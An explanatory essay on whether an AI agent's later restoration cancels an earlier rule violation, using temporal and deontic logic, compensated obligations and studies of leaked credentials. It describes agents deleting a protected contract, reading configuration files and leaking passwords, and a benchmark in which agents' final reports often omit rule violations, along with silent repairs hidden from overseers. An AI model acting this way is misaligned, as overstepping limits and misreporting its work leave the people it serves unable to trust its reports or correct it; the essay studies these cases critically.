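# Whether restoring the prior state cancels a violation by an AI agent

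## What it would mean to cancel a violation

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as opening files, running commands, sending messages and changing settings. People give agents rules along with their tasks, and agents sometimes break those rules. Many actions on a computer are easy to reverse. For example, an administrator can restore a deleted file from a backup or revoke a leaked password. Computer scientists, lawyers and psychologists have all considered how such a reversal affects the earlier violation, and their answers differ.

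### One file and two rules

Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy a shared folder and tells it never to delete the signed contract stored there. At 10:00 the agent deletes the contract. At 10:05 it restores an identical copy from a backup. At 10:10 it reports that the folder is tidy, then stops.

A run (also called a trace or a trajectory) is the full sequence of the agent's actions and the states they produce. "Never delete this file" is a conduct rule, which covers what the agent does at any point in the run. The company could instead have written an end-state rule, such as "the file must exist when you finish", which covers only how things stand when the run is over. A violation is an event in the run that a rule in force forbids, or a failure to do what a rule requires by its deadline. In this example, the violation is the deletion at 10:00. Restoration is any later step, by the agent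 or someone else, that returns the affected system to its earlier state. In this example, the restoration is the copying at 10:05.

This run satisfies the end-state rule and breaks the conduct rule. The difference is already visible at 10:02, while the file is still missing. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) studies software that checks business processes against rules while they run. The software returns one of four verdicts. A temporary violation means the run currently breaks the rule but could still continue in a way that satisfies it. A permanent violation means no continuation can satisfy the rule. Satisfaction can also be temporary or permanent. Applied to the contract, the verdicts are as follows.

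| Time | Event | File exists | "The file must exist at the end" | "Never delete this file" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:55 | The run begins | Yes | Temporary satisfaction | Temporary satisfaction |
| 10:00 | The agent deletes the file | No | Temporary violation | Permanent violation |
| 10:05 | The agent restores the file | Yes | Temporary satisfaction | Permanent violation |
| 10:10 | The run ends | Yes | Satisfied | Violated |

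Automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions in advance, has a standard notation that can express both sorts of requirement. *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (Marzal, Babli and colleagues, 2017) explains the version that planners used at an international competition in 2006. If a plan passes through the states S0, S1 and so on up to Sn, an "at end" condition must be true in Sn, and an "always" condition must be true in every state from S0 to Sn. A program searching for a plan can therefore discard a partial plan as soon as it breaks an "always" condition, but can check an "at end" condition only once the plan is complete. The notation treats an unmarked goal as "at end". More recent work, such as *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (2025), also lists the goal and the constraints as separate parts of the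 problem.

English has no such default. A manager who writes "keep the contract safe" may mean either rule, and an agent has to guess.

The planners' "always" is about states, while "never delete" is about an act. If a disk fails and the contract is lost, a rule that the file must exist at every moment is broken, although the agent has deleted nothing. In *Deontic Dynamic Logic*, a retrospective on one family of logics of obligation and permission, Meyer (2019) calls these two kinds of rule "ought-to-be" and "ought-to-do", and describes earlier work arguing that the first does not reduce to the second. In the contract example, the agent breaks both rules at once because its act removes the file.

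### Four things that restoration might cancel

People who say that putting the file back "cancels" the violation may have any of four things in mind.

One is the record, meaning the finding that the agent broke the rule. For a rule of the form "this event never happens", the logic is short. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018), a paper on secure compilation, uses such a rule as an example: any run that breaks it has an opening stretch that ends with the forbidden event, and every longer run with the same opening still contains that event. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) calls the bad thing in rules of this class "irremediable", since no future event can remedy it. Restoring the contract adds an event to the run and takes none away. (Some formal systems do count a violation followed by its prescribed remedy as lawful, though less than ideal, but their authors have to write the remedy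 into the rule.)

Evidence of the violation can be missing after the prior state is restored. If the company's only log is an hourly snapshot of the folder, the contract appears at 9:30 and 10:30, and nothing shows that it was removed in between. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) points out that one run can yield several different logs, and that monitors reading those logs may give different results on whether the agent broke a rule. In the paper's example, an agent acquires a resource and then delegates the work on it to a sub-agent. One log shows the first agent releasing the resource before the sub-agent starts, and another shows the release after the sub-agent finishes. Only one of the two logs complies with a rule against acquiring the resource twice without a release in between. A log that shows no violation is therefore weaker evidence of good conduct than it looks, particularly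 after a restoration.

Cancelling a violation could also mean cancelling its harm, and this is where restoration has its best claim. If nobody wanted the contract between 10:00 and 10:05, it is hard to name anyone who is worse off at 10:06. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026), which presents a benchmark for rule-following in multi-agent systems, separates harm from the record of whether a rule was violated. An auditor, which can be a program or a language model, reviews the whole run. In the basic version, it marks each rule 1 if the agents violated it and 0 if they did not. Severity is then calculated with weights, because some violations do materially more harm than others. Such a scheme could leave the contract's mark at 1 and give it very little weight.

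Blame is a third, and with it any penalty: the company may cut the agent's access, or stop paying the firm that supplied it. In experiments, people's judgments of blame do not follow neatly from either the record or the harm. *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame* reports studies in which participants judged people who had caused harm by accident. Whether the outcome was bad or neutral affected how much punishment participants assigned more than it affected how wrong they thought the act was. In another of the studies, participants who were told to share the victim's pain punished the person who had caused the accident more, but their ratings of wrongness did not change. This supports treating "was it wrong?" and "what should follow?" as separate questions. It is less direct evidence on restoration, because a harm that was undone still happened, and people may react to it differently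 than to a harm that never occurred.

The last is the duty to tell someone. At 10:10 the company reads, correctly, that its folder is tidy, but it does not learn that the agent deletes files it has been told to leave alone. A restoration that the agent does not report to the people it works for is a silent repair. A better repair makes those people less likely to find out by themselves, whereas a copy with the wrong date would at least prompt a question.

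*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 openly available models on office tasks in simulated organisations, where the agent could not fully complete the task without breaking a rule. The agents' final reports often did not disclose the violation. Ignorance of the rule explains little of this. In runs where the software pressed the agent to continue until the task was done, there were 1,016 violations of rules kept in internal documents, and in 98.3% of them the rule had appeared in front of the agent before it first used a work tool. The benchmark did not test repair, so it leaves open whether an agent that has restored the prior state is more or less likely to disclose the violation.

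Restoring the prior state can cancel a violation in some of these four senses but not others. It may remove the harm without changing the duty to tell, or reduce the blame while the damage continues to spread. A single yes or no answer will usually hide these differences.

### Three facts that vary between cases

The contract example is deliberately simple. The agent made the repair itself, the copy was perfect, and nobody noticed the gap. Real incidents differ in all three respects.

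The effect of a restoration depends partly on who does it. If the agent restores the file, as here, it deserves some credit for detecting the problem and acting on it. If the owner finds the file missing and restores it, the owner already knows about the deletion, has lost time over it, and owes the agent no credit. If an outside firm restores it, such as the company that hosts the folder, strangers learn of the incident and may send a bill. Meyer describes a way to credit a repair without losing sight of what made it necessary, which is to classify each act by the change it makes. An act that takes the system from a state without a violation to a state with one is a "deontic deterioration", and an act that removes a violation is a "deontic improvement". The deletion at 10:00 gets the first label and the copying at 10:05 gets the second, which does not replace the first.

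Restorations also differ in how complete they are. Last night's backup lacks this morning's edits, and a copy with the right words may have lost its list of authorised readers or its version history. Research on whether agents can recover from mistakes tends to define success by comparing states. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, lets a run drift into an error state and then tests whether the agent can get back to a target state. This is a sensible measure of skill at recovery, but how complete a recovery looks depends on what the description of the state includes. A description that covers only the file's contents would miss the loss of its list of readers.

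Whether restoring the prior state cancels a violation also depends on whether anyone outside acted in the meantime. For example, a colleague might look for the contract at 10:03, find nothing, and tell the customer by phone that no signed copy exists. The customer then signs with a competitor. Copying the file back at 10:05 doesn't undo the phone call. The time between a violation and the restoration is the window of exposure, and a short window makes such a reaction less likely but doesn't rule it out.

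Barke and Murali make a related distinction between violations from which a run can recover and those that cross "a point of no return". Their examples of the second kind include a sent email, a submitted order, disclosed private information and a committed "destructive operation". Deleting the contract looks like a destructive operation, but in the example it took five minutes to reverse. Whether the deletion crosses the point of no return depends on whether a backup existed, and the agent may or may not have checked for one first.

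### "No harm, no foul" and "what is done is done"

Most people who hear the story of the contract lean one way or the other at once.

The case for "no harm, no foul" starts from the purpose of rules. The company objected to the deletion only because it wanted to keep its contract, which it still has. A compliance officer who spends an afternoon on a five-minute deletion that did no harm has less time for files that are really gone. Computer systems also have recycle bins, undo buttons and version histories so that people can easily recover from mistakes, and a standard that treats a reversed mistake like an unreversed one loses part of that benefit. It also weakens the incentive to repair, because if the penalty is the same whether or not the file is restored, whoever answers for the agent gains nothing by having it put the file back.

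Some research suggests that people often judge conduct by its outcome. Gino, Moore and Bazerman (2008), in *No harm, no foul*, report six studies in which the same questionable behaviour drew more ethical condemnation when it happened to turn out badly than when it turned out well. They call this a bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated a classic 1988 experiment with 692 participants instead of the original 20 and again found an effect of outcomes, but they studied judgments of how good a decision was, not how ethical it was. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* describes an attempt to repeat one study from a later paper in the same line of work on ethics, and its main preregistered analysis did not reproduce the result. People do seem to judge decisions by how they turn out, but it is less certain how far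 they judge wrongdoing the same way. Even if they commonly do, they may be mistaken.

"What is done is done" starts from the words of the rule. The company said "never delete", and the agent deleted a contract. The contract survived because there was a backup, and possibly because of luck. A company deciding whether to let the agent work on the next folder, which may have no backup, learns far more from the deletion at 10:00 than from the restored contract at 10:10. Another argument for this view is about incentives. If a repair cancels the violation, an agent can break any rule when it expects to be able to repair the damage afterwards.

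Logicians have faced a version of this problem. In the system Meyer proposed in 1988, whether an action is permitted depends only on the state it ends in. Ron van der Meyden observed in 1996 that such a system permits someone to kill the president and then do something harmless, provided that the harmless act is permitted once the president is dead. His alternative permits a sequence of steps only if every step is permitted. By that standard, nothing the agent does at 10:05 can make the sequence that began at 10:00 permitted.

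The example is a little unfair to defenders of "no harm, no foul", because the president is still dead at the end and a fuller description of the end state would show it. The restored contract is a harder test, because there the end state has nothing wrong with it. The formal point about irremediable events does not settle the matter either, since it follows from the word "never" and does not show whether the company was wise to use that word. A defender of "no harm, no foul" can reply that "never delete" was short for "make sure we still have it". An opponent can answer that the company may have had good reason to forbid the act itself, for example because it could not count on anyone noticing in time that the file was gone.

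## Data collected illegally and destroyed unread: how formal rules treat a reversed violation

A rule-maker can avoid much of this argument by stating in the rule itself what effect a repair has. In *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014), Guido Governatori, then a computer scientist at the Australian research centre NICTA, invents a short Privacy Act that does this. He wanted to know whether a logic that engineers use to check software could also check compliance with the law. His Act draws on Australian privacy legislation of 2012, which has sections with the same logical structure.

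The Act has three sections:

- Section 1 forbids collecting personal information, except under a court order.
- Section 2 makes it a defence to illegal collection to destroy the personal information before accessing it.
- Section 3 forbids collecting medical information, unless the collector has permission to collect personal information.

The Act defines personal and medical information so that the two do not overlap.

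Suppose a firm with no court order collects some personal information and, at the same time, some medical information. It then realises that it had no right to the personal information and destroys it unread. Governatori concludes that the firm has still broken the Act. Section 2 excuses the collection of the personal information, which would have needed no excuse if the firm had had permission. Because the firm never had permission, the exception in Section 3 does not apply, and collecting the medical information was illegal.

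Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including corporate counsel, high court judges and law professors, and all agreed that the medical collection was illegal. He calls this a "pseudo empirical validation", since only a court or a similar body could decide the question for a real statute.

### Compliant, weakly compliant and not compliant

Governatori sorts the possible cases as follows.

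| Court order | What the firm does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Collects either kind of information, both or neither | Compliant |
| No | Collects neither kind | Compliant |
| No | Collects only personal information and destroys it unread | Weakly compliant |
| No | Collects personal information and does not destroy it unread | Not compliant |
| No | Collects medical information, whatever else it does | Not compliant |

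The weakly compliant firm has committed a compensated violation, meaning a violation followed by the remedy the rules prescribe. Governatori treats its conduct as legal but less ideal than never having collected the information.

Lam, Hashmi and Kumar (2020), in *Towards a Formal Framework for Partial Compliance of Business Processes*, give the example of an invoice due within 15 days. A customer who misses the deadline has another 7 days to pay, with 3% daily interest, and after that a further penalty applies. One customer pays on time, while another pays three weeks late with the interest and penalty. Both have settled the bill, but Lam and his co-authors class the late payer as only partially compliant and note that the delay may have hurt the supplier's cash flow.

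Logicians call the duty to pay interest a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it arises only when someone has failed in another duty. In *Logic of Violations*, Governatori and Rotolo (2006) built a logic for such duties, in which a norm stays in force after someone breaks it. They call a situation ideal if nobody has broken the norm, sub-ideal if someone has broken it but then provided the remedy, and non-ideal if someone has broken it without providing the remedy.

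### How a logic of time misreads the Act

Linear Temporal Logic (LTL) is a notation for describing what happens during a run. Its operator G ("globally") means that something is true now and at every later moment, and its operator F ("eventually") means that something is true now or at some later moment. "Never A" means the same as "not eventually A", so G¬A is equivalent to ¬FA, where ¬ means "not".

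Governatori uses four letters for the events in the Act:

- A: the firm collects personal information.
- B: the firm destroys that information unread.
- C: the firm has a court order.
- D: the firm collects medical information.

A prohibition on collecting personal information becomes G¬A. Permission is harder to express because LTL has no symbol for it. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, usually defines permission as the absence of a prohibition. Negating G¬A gives ¬G¬A, which is equivalent to FA. Governatori therefore writes "the firm may collect personal information" as FA, although FA means that the firm does collect it at some point.

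The defence in Section 2 also needs some work. A natural first attempt is "if G¬A and A, then B must follow", but this condition can never be met. G¬A already includes the present moment, so it contradicts A. Governatori instead defines a new operator, ⊗, where φ ⊗ ψ means "φ is required, and ψ compensates for a failure of φ". For a run σ, with σᵢ standing for the part of the run from moment i onwards, the truth condition is:

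σ ⊨ φ ⊗ ψ if and only if

- for every i ≥ 0, σᵢ ⊨ φ; or
- there are j and k, with 0 ≤ j ≤ k, such that σⱼ ⊨ ¬φ and σₖ ⊨ ψ.

In words, either φ always holds, or φ fails at some moment and ψ holds at that moment or later. The whole Act can then be written as four formulas.

| Formula | Intended meaning | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| N1: ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B) | Without a court order, collecting personal information is forbidden, and destroying it unread compensates | The same |
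| N2: C → FA | A court order permits the firm to collect personal information | If the firm has a court order, it collects personal information at some point |
| N3: G¬A → G¬D | Without permission to collect personal information, collecting medical information is forbidden | If the firm never collects personal information, it never collects medical information |
| N4: FA → FD | Permission to collect personal information brings permission to collect medical information | If the firm collects personal information at some point, it collects medical information at some point |

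In the firm's run, there is never a court order. The firm collects both kinds of information at moment 1 and destroys the personal information at moment 2. Checking the formulas from the start of the run gives the following results:

1. N1 is true. There is no court order, so ¬A ⊗ B has to hold. The requirement ¬A fails at moment 1 and the remedy B occurs at moment 2, which satisfies the second part of the truth condition.
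2. N2 is true because its condition, a court order, is never met.
3. N3 is true because its condition is not met either. The firm did collect personal information, so G¬A is false and the ban on medical collection never applies.
4. N4 is true because the firm collected personal information at some point (FA) and medical information at some point (FD).

All four formulas are also true when checked from each later moment. The logic therefore classes the firm as compliant, although the table above and the legal professionals class it as non-compliant. The error arises at N3. The ban on medical collection should lapse only if the firm had permission to collect personal information, but in these formulas it lapses as soon as the firm collects any, legally or not.

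The formulas also make the opposite error, classing a weakly compliant firm as non-compliant. Suppose a more careful firm illegally collects personal information, destroys it unread and never collects medical information. The table classes this firm as weakly compliant. But FA is true of its run and FD is false, so N4 is false and the logic classes the firm as non-compliant. Governatori notes that N3 and N4 together make FA and FD equivalent, and calls this side effect harmless for his purposes. The equivalence does suggest that much of the trouble comes from using F for permission, rather than from anything peculiar to repairs.

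Governatori accepts that objection, up to a point. He replies that F is the natural choice if permission is the absence of a prohibition, and that a logic with no way to express permission could not represent an Act like this one at all. He also says that he has shown only that one formalisation fails, and not that LTL could never represent the case. (*Expressibility of norms in temporal logic* is a later note responding to his argument.)

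Replacing N3 and N4 with G(D → C), which means that the firm collects medical information only when it has a court order, gives the right answers for medical collection. Governatori considers a related approach, in which people first decide which runs are legal and then derive the formulas from those runs. He calls this useless, because by then people have done all the legal reasoning themselves. His objection partly applies to G(D → C) too, since someone had to notice that a court order is the only source of permission in the Act. Once written, however, the formula can check runs that nobody has judged in advance.

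### Being excused and having had permission

Section 2 of the Act gives the firm a defence but not a court order, and it does not change what the firm was allowed to do when it collected the data. This matters in practice whenever one rule depends on a permission that another rule grants.

Suppose a company lets an agent email contracts to customers only if the agent has permission to edit them. An agent without that permission edits a contract, reverses the edit a minute later, and then emails the contract to a customer. The company may excuse the edit because the original text was restored. The email is still a violation, because reversing the edit did not give the agent permission to edit contracts. A monitoring program would make the same mistake as the formulas if it inferred that the agent had this permission from its past edits and lack of outstanding violations.

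Governatori traces the paradox to the way some logics define permission. In these logics, an act is permitted if it occurs in at least one legal state. So if a compensated violation leads to a state that counts as legal, the violation itself is permitted. He says the paradox is easy to reproduce in standard deontic logic and conjectures that it affects any logic that defines permission this way, but he leaves it to others to check which logics are affected.

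### Bad events that no later step removes

Even if the collection at moment 1 is excused, it remains in the run. Computer scientists have a general way to describe rules that a single event can break permanently. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) sets out a method for proving that programs made of several simultaneous processes work correctly. It divides the properties to be proved into "safety" and "liveness", terms Lamport took from Petri nets, an earlier theory of concurrent systems. Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, while a liveness property requires that something good eventually does.

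Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave an exact definition. A rule P is a safety property if every run that breaks P has an opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy P. In symbols, with σ[1..i] for the first i states of the run σ, and β for any continuation:

σ ⊭ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every β, σ[1..i]β ⊭ P.

In the lecture slides *Safety and Liveness*, Tripakis (2019) calls such an opening stretch a "bad prefix". The definition matters for restoration because it requires the bad event to happen at an identifiable point but lets the rule-maker choose what that event is.

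Much depends on that choice in the run where the agent deletes the contract at 10:00 and restores it at 10:05. The company could have given the agent any of three rules. In the formulas below, "del" means the agent deletes the contract, "file" means the contract is in the folder, and "end" means the run has finished. Plain LTL has no clock, so the third formula uses a version of F with a ten-minute limit.

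| Rule | Formula | Bad event | Result for this run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never delete the contract | G¬del | The agent deletes the contract | Broken at 10:00 |
| The contract must be present at the end | G(end → file) | The run ends with the contract missing | Satisfied |
| Any deletion is restored within ten minutes | G(del → F≤10 file) | Ten minutes pass after a deletion and the contract has not returned | Satisfied |

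All three rules are safety properties. A run that ends with the contract missing has broken the end-state rule as permanently as a deletion breaks "never delete". Alpern and Schneider give a similar example, in which the bad event is a program stopping in the wrong state. Restoring the contract at 10:05 satisfies the second and third rules because their bad events have not yet happened and the restoration prevents them, but it does not satisfy "never delete", whose bad event happened five minutes earlier.

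If the agent had restored the contract at 10:12 and stopped at 10:15, it would also have broken the ten-minute rule but still satisfied the end-state rule.

Without its deadline, the third formula would require only that any deletion is eventually followed by a restoration, which is a liveness property. No unfinished run can permanently violate such a rule, because the restoration could still happen. If an agent deleted the contract in January and had not restored it by June, a monitor still could not report a permanent violation.

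The end-state rule has a different weakness, since some runs never end. Lamport recalls that he had to go beyond earlier proof methods because they dealt with programs that finish, and few of the multiprocess algorithms he was studying were supposed to finish. An agent that looks after a shared folder all year raises the same difficulty, because the rule "the contract must be present when you finish" may never apply to it.

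A checker has to apply G¬del from the start of the run. G covers the present and future but not the past, so a checker that starts at 10:06 will find the formula true from then on.

### Duties that continue after a breach

Breaking a rule usually does not release anyone from it. Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, calls a duty "perdurant" if it still applies after it is violated. His example is an Australian telecommunications code of practice that requires a supplier to acknowledge an emailed complaint within two working days. A supplier that misses the deadline has broken the code but still has to acknowledge the complaint.

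Governatori and a company subject to the code translated the code's section on complaints into formal rules to test a compliance-checking program called Regorous. They found 90 distinct duties to achieve something and classed only 5 of them as lapsing once broken. A customer whose complaint goes unanswered for three days still wants an answer, so it makes sense for the duty to answer to outlast the breach. This is only one section of one code, but complaint handling is probably not unusual in this respect.

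The company should therefore state in the ten-minute rule what happens if the contract is still missing at 10:11. If the duty lapses at the deadline, a late agent has no further reason under the rule to restore the contract. If the duty is perdurant, meaning that it continues after the deadline, the agent has broken the rule and still has to restore the contract.

Prohibitions can persist in the same way. If the agent deletes the contract again at 10:07, that is a second violation, and the restoration at 10:05 does not repair it. The ⊗ operator defined earlier does not capture this, because its truth condition requires only one violation and one remedy at the same moment or later. A firm could collect personal information, destroy it unread, collect it again and keep it, and still satisfy ¬A ⊗ B. Governatori says that the operator is adequate for his example and that he did not intend to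 give a full account of compensation. Anyone using it to monitor an agent would need a stricter version in which each violation has its own remedy.

Even a perdurant duty may be of little use once a run has passed what Barke and Murali call a point of no return, because the duty may by then be impossible to fulfil. They call recoverable violations "wrong turns", which include relying on stale data, skipping a confirmation and choosing an incompatible item. After a wrong turn, a monitor can block the next action, ask for the missing evidence or make the agent plan again. After a point of no return, they recommend aborting or restarting the task, or escalating the problem.

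In one example, an agent tries to refund $127 for order 4821. The rules require the returned item to have arrived, but the record shows that the customer has not shipped it. The monitor blocks the refund before any money moves, so the agent can recover easily, and it asks for confirmation of the return instead.

Barke and Murali's "recoverable" differs from Alpern and Schneider's "remediable". If an agent obtains a required confirmation only after acting, the task may be back on course, but the agent has still broken the rule that confirmation must come first. Barke and Murali are mainly concerned with what the system should do next, and their distinction is more useful for that purpose.

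Under the Privacy Act, destroying the information counts as a defence only if it happens before anyone at the firm accesses it. In Governatori's formulas, the single letter B covers both the destruction and its timing, so applying them depends on someone being able to tell whether the information was read before it was destroyed. A system that logs deletions but not reads could not check this.

### Could every prohibition have a repair clause?

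One objection to the three formulas is that if a rule's wording decides whether a restoration counts, anyone can turn a violation into compliance by adding "unless you put it back" to the prohibition. On this view, the "never delete" rule stays broken after a restoration only because of how it happened to be worded.

This objection has a respectable tradition behind it. Governatori and Rotolo point out that the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen described legal obligations as norms that stipulate sanctions, and that the logician Alan Ross Anderson defined an obligation as a duty to do something or else repair the failure through a sanction. If Kelsen and Anderson were right, most prohibitions already have a clause of this sort, even if it is unwritten.

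Any rule φ can be extended to φ ⊗ ψ, but the result is a different rule, and a run that satisfies it may still have broken φ. If the company said "never delete" and the agent behaved as if the rule were "never delete without restoring", the agent replaced the company's rule with its own. The company might have agreed to that change if the agent had asked.

There are also two ways to add the clause. One is to drop the prohibition and keep only a duty to restore, as in the ten-minute rule. A deletion is then not a violation, so there is no violation for a prompt restoration to cancel. The other is to keep the prohibition and prescribe a remedy for breaking it, as the Privacy Act does. Governatori stresses that such a remedy presupposes a violation. If the Act required firms to destroy personal information whenever they collected it, a firm with a court order would have to destroy information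 it was entitled to keep. The defence can therefore apply only once it is established that the collection was illegal. Because this repair clause depends on the finding that someone broke the rule, it cannot remove that finding.

Governatori and Rotolo prove that a rule is always satisfied if its remedy is always true, so "Never delete the contract, or else carry on" forbids nothing. A duty to restore is more demanding, but how much more depends on the circumstances. Where backups are automatic and restoring takes one click, an agent could delete the contract a hundred times a day and still comply with the ten-minute rule. If the company wants colleagues to be able to find the contract at any moment, the rewritten rule no longer ensures that they can.

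However, Governatori notes that not all violations can be compensated. A drafter could add "unless you delete your copy" to a rule against reading patients' medical records, but anyone who had read the records would still know what was in them.

A repair clause can also hide the difference between obeying a rule and repairing a breach of it. The truth condition for ⊗ is met both by a firm that never collects the information and by one that collects it and then destroys it. Governatori and Rotolo warn about this in their own system, where they treat a rule with a remedy as an ordered choice in which both options are acceptable but the first is better. A compliance report that gives only a pass or a fail omits that order. It also omits information that the company could use to find faults, since Barke and Murali treat repeated violations as evidence that a prompt, a tool or a policy lacks a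 constraint it needs.

Ordinary instructions often don't make clear which of these rules they express. Suppose the company writes, "Never delete the contract. If you do delete it, restore it immediately." In Governatori and Rotolo's system, these two sentences merge into a single rule with a remedy, so a run in which the agent deletes and then restores the contract is sub-ideal but acceptable. In his later paper on the Privacy Act, Governatori allows that some duties triggered by a violation do not legally compensate for it. Treating the instruction to restore the contract as a duty of this kind seems closer to what most managers would mean. They would want the contract back, but they would be surprised to learn that their instruction had made deleting it acceptable.

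## A credential published and then revoked

A credential is information, such as a password, that a computer system accepts as proof that someone may use it. Programs more often use API keys and tokens, which are long strings of characters that a service issues and a program sends with each request. (An API, or application programming interface, is the part of a service that other programs connect to.) The service usually checks only the string, so anyone with a copy can use it from anywhere.

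Suppose a company asks a coding agent to connect its website to an online storage service and tells it never to publish a credential. At 10:00 the agent uploads code containing the company's storage key to a public web page. At 10:30 the company revokes the key, so the storage service stops accepting it. Nobody can use the key after that, but a stranger had already used it at 10:12 to get the company's files, and revoking it doesn't undo that access.

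Revoking a published key restores the company's control over who can get in, but it does not make the key secret again. In that respect, it differs from copying a deleted contract back into its folder, which restores the contract itself. The revoked key is useless, so its secrecy no longer matters, and the company usually issues a new one, a procedure that security staff call rotation.

### How a coding agent comes to publish a key

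Much of the evidence on leaked keys comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A project's folder there is called a repository, and each saved set of changes is a commit. Anyone can read a public repository, including its past commits.

Developers often keep working keys in a separate file, commonly named .env, which should never leave their computers. *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, a blog post by the software company Docker, describes how a key gets from that file into a commit. An agent connecting a program to a service opens the .env file to find out what the key is called. The text the language model is working from then includes the key itself, and the model may copy it into a settings file or a test where a placeholder belongs.

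Keys can also leak through a program's ordinary output. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines add-on packages that combine code with written instructions for an agent. If the code prints a key to the screen, the key enters the agent's context. Tools that search source code for keys do not check this output.

A user's post on Google's developer forum, *Security post-mortem & suggestion*, describes an agent that put an API key in a web application's browser code, where any visitor could have extracted it. The user had given the agent a security directive beforehand and complains that it gave no warning. The user has since revoked the key. This is one person's account, but it has the same steps as the storage example, an instruction followed by a publication and a revocation.

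Another leak came to light in November 2026. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reports that a coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the stored settings on the computer instead and leaked working passwords. The assistant had read entire configuration files repeatedly over ten sessions. TechRadar published the article with a tag naming NordLayer, a security company, so the story may have come from a firm with a commercial interest in it.

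### How often keys leak

GitGuardian's yearly report, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), reports that programmers added 28.65 million new credentials to public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. GitGuardian sells software for finding leaked credentials, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking large. Over the same period, the number of public commits grew by about 43%, to 1.94 billion, so the number of leaks per commit fell by about 6%.

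GitGuardian also looked at commits that name Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a co-author. It puts their leak rate at 3.2% for the year, against 1.5% for all public commits. Several details make this gap hard to interpret:

- From April onwards, Claude Code commits contained about twice as many lines as other commits for much of the year. Twice the leaks in twice the code suggests a similar rate per line.
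- The rate peaked in August at 31 leaked credentials per 1,000 commits and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for human programmers. Claude Code produced far more commits in December than in January, so the yearly average describes its recent behaviour poorly.
- A yearly average of 3.2% is slightly higher than the August peak of 31 per 1,000. That is impossible if GitGuardian counted both in the same way.
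- A human developer can edit, accept or override what the agent wrote before publishing it. GitGuardian itself warns against reading the gap as a simple failure of the tool.

The figures show that commits written with an agent's help often contain credentials, but not how often an agent published one without a person's involvement.

### Removing a key from view does not revoke it

Deleting a published key from a page restores the page but leaves the key working. Truffle Security, which sells detection tools, reports in *Leaked and Still Live* that it found more than 22,000 working credentials on the code-hosting sites GitLab and Bitbucket in late 2025. Six months after the first scan, 80.9% still worked, although the company had alerted users and service providers.

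In 33% of the repositories with live credentials, the developer had replaced the key with a placeholder in a new commit. The old commit still contained the key, and a simple command displays it. Others deleted the repository or made it private (2.3%), but automated scanners had probably copied the key by then. Deleting the repository can also make it harder to revoke the key, because the owner may no longer be able to tell which key it was. A few developers rewrote the repository's history (0.9%), but the hosting sites kept the old commits, and anyone who knew a commit's identifier could still open it.

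*How Bad Can It Git?* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019) tracked credentials leaked on GitHub in 2018 and found the same habit. Developers removed about 6% of them from the current version of their code within an hour of discovery, and 19% within 16 days. The paper found no rewritten histories among the repositories where developers had removed a credential.

An agent can satisfy the end-state rule "the code must contain no credentials when you finish" and still leave a working key in public. The rule covers only the current version of the code, but older versions may still contain the key, and the storage service may still accept it.

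Truffle Security's 80.9% probably overstates how rarely people revoke keys, because its sample contained only keys that had survived until the scan. Leon, in *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked*, avoids some of this problem by following 10,000 credentials on GitHub from the time they leaked. After 31 days, 74% still worked, and the developers who did revoke a key mostly did so in the first three days. (The title goes further than a one-month study can support.)

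GitGuardian offers a plausible reason for the delay. Companies copy the same key into many programs and settings, and revoking it breaks any they forget to update. An agent, like a developer, may also lack permission to revoke a key, and then it cannot carry out the repair alone.

### How quickly strangers try a leaked key

Meli and his co-authors measured how soon a stranger could find a newly published string. They uploaded a known string to GitHub once a minute for 24 hours and searched for it each time until it appeared. The median time was 20 seconds, and the longest was more than four minutes. These times are a useful baseline for how soon a leaked key could be found, but the experiment did not measure how soon someone would use it.

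Researchers plant decoy keys to measure how soon someone actually uses a published key. A decoy looks like a working credential but gives access to nothing valuable, and each attempt to use it leaves a record. Most of these experiments use keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage.

*Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) reports an experiment by Codatus, which plans to sell alerts about changes to repository settings. Codatus put an AWS key in each of 75 repositories. It made each repository public for one of five periods, from 60 seconds to 12 hours, with 15 repositories per period, and then made it private again. The earliest use of a key came after 6 minutes, and most first uses came at around 8 minutes. No outsider used a key from the repositories that were public for 60 seconds, though the experimenter, who posts online as peternovakdev,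 had expected that to be long enough for someone to do so.

Outsiders used the keys 139 times. One operation made 126 of these attempts, only checking that the keys still worked. A different machine made 8 similar checks. The remaining 5 attempts came from one computer that tried to list the machines and databases in the account behind the key, using keys from only 2 of the 75 repositories.

Other experiments compared places where keys might be published. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports a test by the security firm Cybenari, and Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) covers one by Clutch Security. Truffle Security planted keys in one public repository on each of three sites.

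| Experiment | Where the key was | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|
| Codatus | GitHub | First use after 6 minutes, most first uses at about 8 minutes |
| Cybenari | npm, a library of JavaScript packages | Fastest access in under 60 seconds |
| Cybenari | PyPI, a library of Python packages | Fastest access in 119 seconds |
| Cybenari | GitHub | Fastest access in 127 seconds |
| Cybenari | Pastebin, a site for sharing text | Fastest access in 50 minutes |
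| Cybenari | A web server | Fastest access in 47 hours |
| Cybenari | Docker Hub, a library of packaged programs | Fastest access in 6.9 days |
| Clutch Security | GitHub and Docker Hub | Within a few minutes |
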